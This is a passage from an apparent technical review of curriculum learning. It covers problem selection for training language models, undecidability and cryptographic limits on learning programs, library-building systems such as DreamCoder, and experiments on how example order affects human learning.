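The 50% rule clearly beat random choice only on Countdown. The curator did better than both on four of the five tests, but random choice did best on MATH500. On AIME 2024, the curator's model solved only two more problems, nine of 30 instead of seven. Taking the highest score from several checkpoints also favours methods whose scores fluctuate. The curator added about 9% to training time.

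Gu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far their method falls behind one that always picks the most useful problem available. Over N training steps, the shortfall grows at most as N<sup>2/3</sup>V<sup>1/3</sup>, where V measures how much the usefulness of the problems changes during training. The proof covers an idealised version that keeps a separate probability for every problem instead of using a neural network. The bound leaves out the usefulness lost by trying problems at random. It also concerns the choice of problems, so it does not guarantee a better final model.

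In *Manifold Bandits*, McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026) tested whether a stronger training signal leads to better performance. They trained Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems and varied only how the problems were chosen. Choosing by expected signal raised the share of problems with mixed results by roughly 40% over random choice, and the models improved faster on the training problems. Another method, dynamic sampling, discards every problem with uniform results and draws again until the batch is full. All the problems in its batches therefore had mixed results, but it took much longer.

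No method was best on all the other tests. Dynamic sampling had the strongest signal but did poorly on Chinese mathematics problems, which were rare in the training set. Its implementation skips surplus problems when a batch overflows, which may have filtered out the rarer types. Choosing problems individually by expected signal also favoured the common types. McKenzie and colleagues therefore built a method that groups problems by how the model represents them internally and spreads its choices across the groups. It did well on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but worse on several of the English mathematics tests. AutoTune's guarantee does not cover such trade-offs, because it concerns performance on the same distribution that supplies the training problems.

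## Why unrestricted programming languages still lack a theory

AutoTune's guarantee covers any fixed class of models that contains a perfect one, and programs can form such a class. Fewer than 2<sup>1001</sup> programs have 1,000 bits or fewer, so d is about 1,000 at most. By the d/ε rule, about 100,000 examples are enough to find a program that is wrong on at most 1% of inputs. The main obstacle is computation, because AutoTune also requires a procedure that fits a model to its examples, and nobody has a fast one for programs in a universal language.

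### Similar programs that behave differently

The theorems for linear models measure progress by the distance between the current parameters and the best ones. Programs have no comparable distance. A program that starts with 1 and multiplies by 2 twenty times returns 1,048,576. Changing one symbol, so that it adds 2 each time, makes it return 41. Programs that look very different can also do the same thing. DreamCoder, a system that learns by writing programs, can sort a list with five function calls, while the same solution takes 32 calls in the language the system started with (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020).

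Comparing behaviour instead of text gives a distance between programs, such as the share of inputs on which they disagree. But this distance need not shrink as the learner approaches the right program. With parities, for example, every wrong guess disagrees with the right one on the same share of inputs.

*Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) proposes making programs continuous by giving each position a probability for every possible symbol. A learner can adjust these probabilities gradually, and an ordinary program is the special case where they are all 0 or 1. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) describes what happens when a universal machine runs one of these uncertain programs. Each time the machine reads a position, it may get the wrong symbol, and some patterns of errors change the output. If a loop reads one position 100 times with a 1% chance of error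 each time, 37% of runs are free of errors.

A learner can then follow gradients, but the proofs for linear models still do not apply because they require a bowl-shaped loss. Clift and colleagues describe programs as singularities, and the loss near a singularity need not be bowl-shaped. Both papers also study Bayesian learning, where the order of independent examples does not affect the final beliefs.

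### Questions that no algorithm can always answer

A theory of curricula for programs would need to determine when to give up on a candidate program, whether the learner has found the right function, and how much an earlier lesson shortens the next program. In a universal language, no algorithm can answer these questions in every case.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will stop. If a program H could, someone could write a program D that runs H on D's own code, loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever", so H would be wrong about D in both cases.

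If we could reliably test whether two programs compute the same function, we could also determine whether any program P stops. We would compare a program that runs P and then prints 0 with one that only prints 0. The two do the same thing exactly when P stops.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and no algorithm can compute it for every object. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above a million bits. That program might take 1,000 bits for its instructions and 20 for the number one million, so about 1,020 bits would produce a string that needs more than a million, which is impossible.

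Uncomputable quantities can still appear in useful definitions. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues, 2026) uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure the structure that two pieces of data reveal only together. For example, if the same block of code appears once in each of two programs, turning it into a function shortens neither program alone but may shorten the pair. The new structure is whatever the best library for the pair contains beyond the best libraries for each program, and its size is the length of the shortest program that produces the pair's library from the other two. As an implication of this definition, the paper suggests ordering lessons so that each builds as much as possible on earlier structure, but it does not prove that this order speeds up learning. Its experiments generate strings and images using computable approximations.

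Time limits make all three questions answerable, but answering them can take a lot of computation. Running a program for a million steps shows whether it stops within that limit. The obvious way to check whether two such programs agree on all 30-bit inputs, however, is to run both on more than a billion inputs. For the shortest program, the question becomes whether some program of at most s bits prints a given string within t steps. Researchers believe that no fast algorithm answers this in general, but according to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), they do not know whether the problem is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Levin proposed a measure with no fixed time limit, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. Computing it takes at most exponential time.

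A learner may not need to compute these lengths. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) describes a learner that needs only approximate samples from the distribution over what random time-limited programs produce. Drawing a sample means writing a random program and running it up to the time limit. Computing the probability of a given string is much harder and, roughly speaking, can be done efficiently only if one-way functions do not exist. But a learner that samples still has to search, because any particular long program is unlikely to come up.

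DreamCoder has to detect equivalent programs to find the parts that its solutions share. It considers only rewritings within three evaluation steps of the original. Even with this limit, two short programs on lists had about 10<sup>14</sup> rewritings, which DreamCoder represents compactly without listing them.

### What random examples cannot teach

Even restricted languages can be too hard to learn from random examples. Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, proved this by treating an eavesdropper as a learner. In the RSA cryptosystem, Alice publishes two numbers, N and e, and anyone can encrypt a message x as the remainder when x<sup>e</sup> is divided by N. With N = 33 and e = 3, the message 4 becomes 31. Alice recovers the 4 by raising 31 to a secret exponent, here 7, and again taking the remainder. Finding that exponent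 is easy with the prime factors of N and apparently very hard without them when N is large.

The eavesdropper can encrypt as many messages as she likes, and each one gives her a labelled example of decryption, such as "31 → 4". If an efficient algorithm could learn decryption from these examples, she could read Alice's messages. So if RSA is secure, decryption is a function with a short program that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

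Kearns and Valiant extended this to simple kinds of concept by adding certain powers of the encrypted message to each example. The eavesdropper can compute these powers herself, so they reveal nothing new, but they let someone with the key decrypt using a logical formula of moderate size. An efficient learner for such formulas could therefore break RSA, even if it did only slightly better than guessing. The same holds for finite automata, which are semiautomata that accept or reject each input depending on the final state, and for simple neural networks with a fixed number of layers. A universal language can express all of these, so learning programs in general is at least as hard.

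The evidence that automata are hard to learn no longer depends on RSA alone. *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (Attias, Reyzin and colleagues, 2025) lists four separate groups of assumptions under which automata are hard to learn from examples, and one of them makes automata hard to learn even when the inputs are uniformly random. Small automata can also compute parities. For chosen bits in a string of length N, 2N + 1 states are enough (*On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata*, 2025), because the automaton only has to track its position and whether the number of 1s among those bits so far is even or odd.

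These theorems imply that a fast program cannot make these classes learnable by sorting, filtering or reweighting random examples of the final task before the learner sees them. The program and the learner together would form one efficient learner that uses only random examples, which the theorems rule out. The same limit applies to difficulty scores computed efficiently from those examples, to self-paced learning and to hard example mining. To make these classes learnable, a curriculum has to supply information that a learner cannot efficiently extract from random examples of the final task.

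### Information that does suffice

The learner might choose inputs and ask for their labels, which is enough to learn ordinary finite automata. Two prefixes lead to different states if adding the same ending to both can make the automaton accept one string and reject the other, so the learner can try endings until it has told all the states apart. Dana Angluin turned this idea into an efficient algorithm in 1987.

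But for many other classes, choosing inputs does not help enough. Angluin and Kharitonov (1995), in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, proved that logical formulas remain hard to learn under cryptographic assumptions. The table combines this result with those that Attias and colleagues list. "Hard" means that no efficient learner works for every distribution of inputs, if the assumptions hold.

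| Target | Random examples | Random examples and chosen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata with one possible next state | Hard | Learnable |
| Finite automata with several possible next states | Hard | Hard |
| Regular expressions (text-search patterns) | Hard | Hard |
| Logical formulas | Hard | Hard |

Automata and regular expressions describe exactly the same sets of strings, but the first and third rows differ because a short regular expression may need an exponentially larger automaton. Whether a set of strings can be learned in time proportional to some power of the program's size therefore depends on the language the program is written in. As of October 2025, it was still unknown whether regular expressions become learnable on uniformly random strings when the learner can choose its questions.

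Showing the learner the intermediate steps is more powerful. A Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, with 10 states and 3 symbols has a rule table of 30 entries. Each entry specifies the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move, so it has 60 possible values, and there are about 10<sup>53</sup> possible tables. A learner that sees only final answers has to find the right table among them. If it sees every step instead, it learns one entry at each step and has the whole program once it has seen all 30 entries.

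Several theorems use this fact. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) proves that even linear models can learn what a Turing machine computes if the training data include the intermediate steps. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) sets a stronger goal, that the number of examples should depend on the size of the program and hardly at all on its running time. This is plausible because a longer run reuses the same 30 entries in the table. *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025) argues that any efficiently computable function is learnable if the learner gets a separate training set for each small part of the computation. Rivest and Sloan's lessons provide the same help for logical formulas, and the oracle in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* provides it for semiautomata.

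Someone has to produce these steps, and a person who can write out every step of a Turing machine's computation usually already has its program. The theorems are more useful when people can carry out a procedure but can't state its rule, or when the aim is to transfer a known procedure to a neural network.

### Networks that imitate other learners

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) presents a further obstacle to any proof that neural networks need a curriculum. It proves that if some efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, then so can some neural network trained by SGD on one example at a time. The network's starting weights make training imitate the efficient algorithm, and they do not depend on which function the network has to learn. The result holds even with limited noise in the training steps.

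The unusual network that learns any parity without a curriculum is one example. Another special network could imitate an algorithm that keeps a frozen library of programs, sorts its examples and replays them, if that algorithm is efficient. The theorem does not contradict Kearns and Valiant's result, because a network can imitate an efficient algorithm only if one exists.

A proof that a curriculum is necessary has to restrict the network's starting weights, batch size or precision. Abbe and Sandon show how with a second theorem. For training with noise of size σ and batches of m examples, the error on new examples is at least

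1/2 − (J/σ) · (1/m + c)<sup>1/4</sup>,

where J measures how strongly the network would respond to random labels during training. The number c is the average squared correlation between two functions drawn at random from the class. Two different parities have no correlation on uniform inputs, so for 20 bits among 100, c is the chance of drawing the same parity twice, about 2 × 10<sup>−21</sup>. If J/σ is 1,000 and each batch has 10<sup>20</sup> examples, the error is at least 0.49, barely better than guessing. With one example per batch, the bound is far below zero and rules out nothing.

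The lower bounds for parities in earlier sections also depend on limited precision or added noise. Abbe and Sandon conjectured that networks with ordinary random starting weights fail on such functions even without noise. A theorem of that kind would be much more informative about the networks people actually train.

### When a library pays for itself

A learner that searches for programs can shorten them by reusing old ones, but a larger library also lengthens the search. With 8 basic instructions, each instruction takes 3 bits, so a 12-instruction program takes 36. If the library gains 56 entries that this program does not use, and the learner treats them as ordinary symbols, each of the 64 symbols takes 6 bits and the same program takes 72. By Solomonoff's estimate, the search then takes 2<sup>36</sup>, or about 69 billion, times as long.

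A library entry may still be worth this cost. In the 64-symbol language, a program beats the original 36 bits only if it has five symbols or fewer, so a single call would have to replace at least eight of the 12 instructions. The cost falls if the learner gives library calls a smaller share of the probability. Suppose it sets aside a share q for calls at each step and divides the rest equally among the 8 instructions:

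| Share of probability for calls | 12 instructions without calls | One call | Instructions a single call must replace to beat 36 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56/64 (all symbols equal) | 72 bits | 6 bits | 8 |
| 1/9 | 38 bits | 9 bits | 4 |
| 1/100 | 36.2 bits | 12.5 bits | 5 |

With a share of 1/100, useless entries add almost nothing to program length, but a useful entry has to be longer before using it shortens a program. Schmidhuber's system limits the harm in a similar way by reserving half its time for fresh programs. None of these codes prevents interposition, in which a library makes a wrong program shorter than the right one.

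Ellis and colleagues describe the size of the search as breadth<sup>depth</sup>, where breadth is the number of likely choices at each step and depth is the length of the program. A library reduces depth but increases breadth. If a system started with eight functions and its library cut a program from 32 calls to five, the search would be smaller until the library held about 600,000 functions. DreamCoder also trains a neural network to predict which functions a task needs, which reduces breadth.

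Cropper (2019), in *Forgetting to Learn Logic Programs*, gives a formula for deciding whether to keep an entry. The programs are logical rules, such as "A is a grandparent of B if A is a parent of C and C is a parent of B". With p relations to choose from and m rule templates that have up to j conditions each, there are at most

(m · p<sup>j+1</sup>)<sup>n</sup>

programs of n rules. Suppose m = 4, j = 2, n = 4 and p = 10, and the learner could keep a one-rule program as an eleventh relation. If the next task needs it, the search shrinks by a factor of about 1,700. If not, the search grows about threefold. On average, keeping the relation pays only if the next task needs it with a probability of at least 68%. With 100 relations instead of 10, an extra one makes less difference, and the threshold falls to 11%.

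Cropper proves that finding the smallest set of relations that still allows the best solution is NP-hard, so a learner needs rules of thumb. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues prove in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) that even choosing the single entry that best shortens a set of programs is NP-complete.

### Systems that build their own libraries

DreamCoder repeats three phases. It searches for programs that solve its tasks, then rewrites the solutions to expose common parts and adds the most useful parts to its library, and finally trains its neural network on solved tasks and on random programs built from the library. Nobody sorts the tasks by difficulty, but the system solves the easy ones first because its search can't yet find solutions to the others. On list problems, it first learned to filter a list, then used that to find the largest element,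 then the n-th largest, and finally to sort.

Before learning, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems held out of training within ten minutes each. After learning, it solved 79.6%. In drawing pictures and building towers, it solved nearly all test tasks, while versions lacking either the library or the neural network solved at most 60%. Starting from the basic operations of the 1959 language Lisp, it solved all 20 introductory programming tasks in about five days on 64 processors. These results show the value of a library, but not of a particular order, because the system could return to every task. They also depend on the set of tasks including useful stepping stones, and there is no theorem for predicting when it will.

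DreamCoder worked with at most 236 tasks. Cropper tested a different learner on up to 20,000 tasks, each with a single example. The learner first tried to solve every task with one rule and added the solutions to its library. It then tried the remaining tasks with two rules, and so on. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2021) notes that learners of this kind find the easier problems by themselves.

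One version of the learner kept everything and another dropped duplicate programs. On tasks that involved building Lego structures, the first version got worse after 12,000 tasks and solved only about 80% of 20,000. The second solved them all in a third of the time. But on tasks that involved moving a robot and a ball around a grid, keeping everything lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point. Cropper's formula for choosing which entries to keep did no better than keeping everything, because it rarely dropped anything. The experiments did not measure how well the programs worked on new examples.

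A library entry's value also depends on future tasks, which the learner has not seen. DreamCoder keeps whatever best shortens its past solutions. Hernandez Cano and colleagues compared this rule with the choices of people who built patterns on a grid and could save any piece for later. One group of 30 people built 14 patterns that each extended an earlier one, and another 30 built 16 patterns in groups of four, where each group of patterns shared a hidden piece. People's choices fitted a strategy of saving pieces for tasks they expected. Neither the DreamCoder-style rule nor a language model reproduced this. The two groups of people built different patterns, so the experiments do not compare two orders of the same tasks.

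### Order effects in people

Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, ran that test with the same examples in two orders. People saw an egg with stripes and spots touch a stick, which then changed length. The hidden rule was that the new length equals the old length times the number of stripes, minus the number of spots. One group first saw three examples with only stripes, then three with both features. Another group saw the same two sets in the reverse order. Everyone could see all six at the end.

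In the group that started with stripes, 44.7% of predictions for new objects followed the rule, compared with 22.6% in the other group and 6% by chance. In their own words, 37.8% of the first group stated the rule, compared with 6% of the second. Of the people who worked out from the first set that one feature multiplies, 79% went on to find the whole rule. In the other group, 89% began with a complicated guess, and half of them kept it or made it more complicated after seeing the simple examples. An ideal Bayesian learner would reach the same beliefs from either order, so the difference comes from limits on people's search.

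Two further experiments, with 240 people, tested whether people reuse an earlier idea as a unit. Some examples fitted both "multiply by stripes, then subtract spots" and "subtract spots, then multiply by stripes". Of the people who learned about multiplying first, 25.4% gave the multiply-then-subtract rule, compared with 8.7% of those who learned about subtracting first. People tended to use their first idea as a part of their second, like a program stored in a library.

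Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026) found in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* that a model with a growing library best explained how people recalled and continued melodies. The model is sensitive to order, like the melody learner that Zhou, Nagy and Wu simulated in 2024, but the experiment did not compare different orders of the same melodies. Teachers seem to take learners' limited resources into account. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (2025), 151 people designed necklaces to teach patterns that learners could reuse. Their examples were simpler than chance would produce, and in a second experiment with 295 people, simpler examples taught the patterns better.

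Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, studied a rule with exceptions. They taught 207 people to sort eight drawings of bugs into two groups. One feature gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong one for the other two. Each person had 240 practice trials with the same number of exceptions. At the end, the share who had learned both the rule and the exceptions was:

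| Order | People | Matched neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions become more common | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Constant mixture | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Exceptions become less common | 19.4% | 29.2% |

Each network trained on exactly the trials one person had seen. Rubruck and colleagues argue that learners settle early on a simple rule and neglect the features it does not use, and that gradually increasing the share of exceptions helps them recover those features. People who had practised simpler tasks beforehand benefited more from the curriculum, as this explanation predicts. But exceptions made up half of the last block in the best order and none of it in the worst, so part of the gap between the two may come from forgetting.
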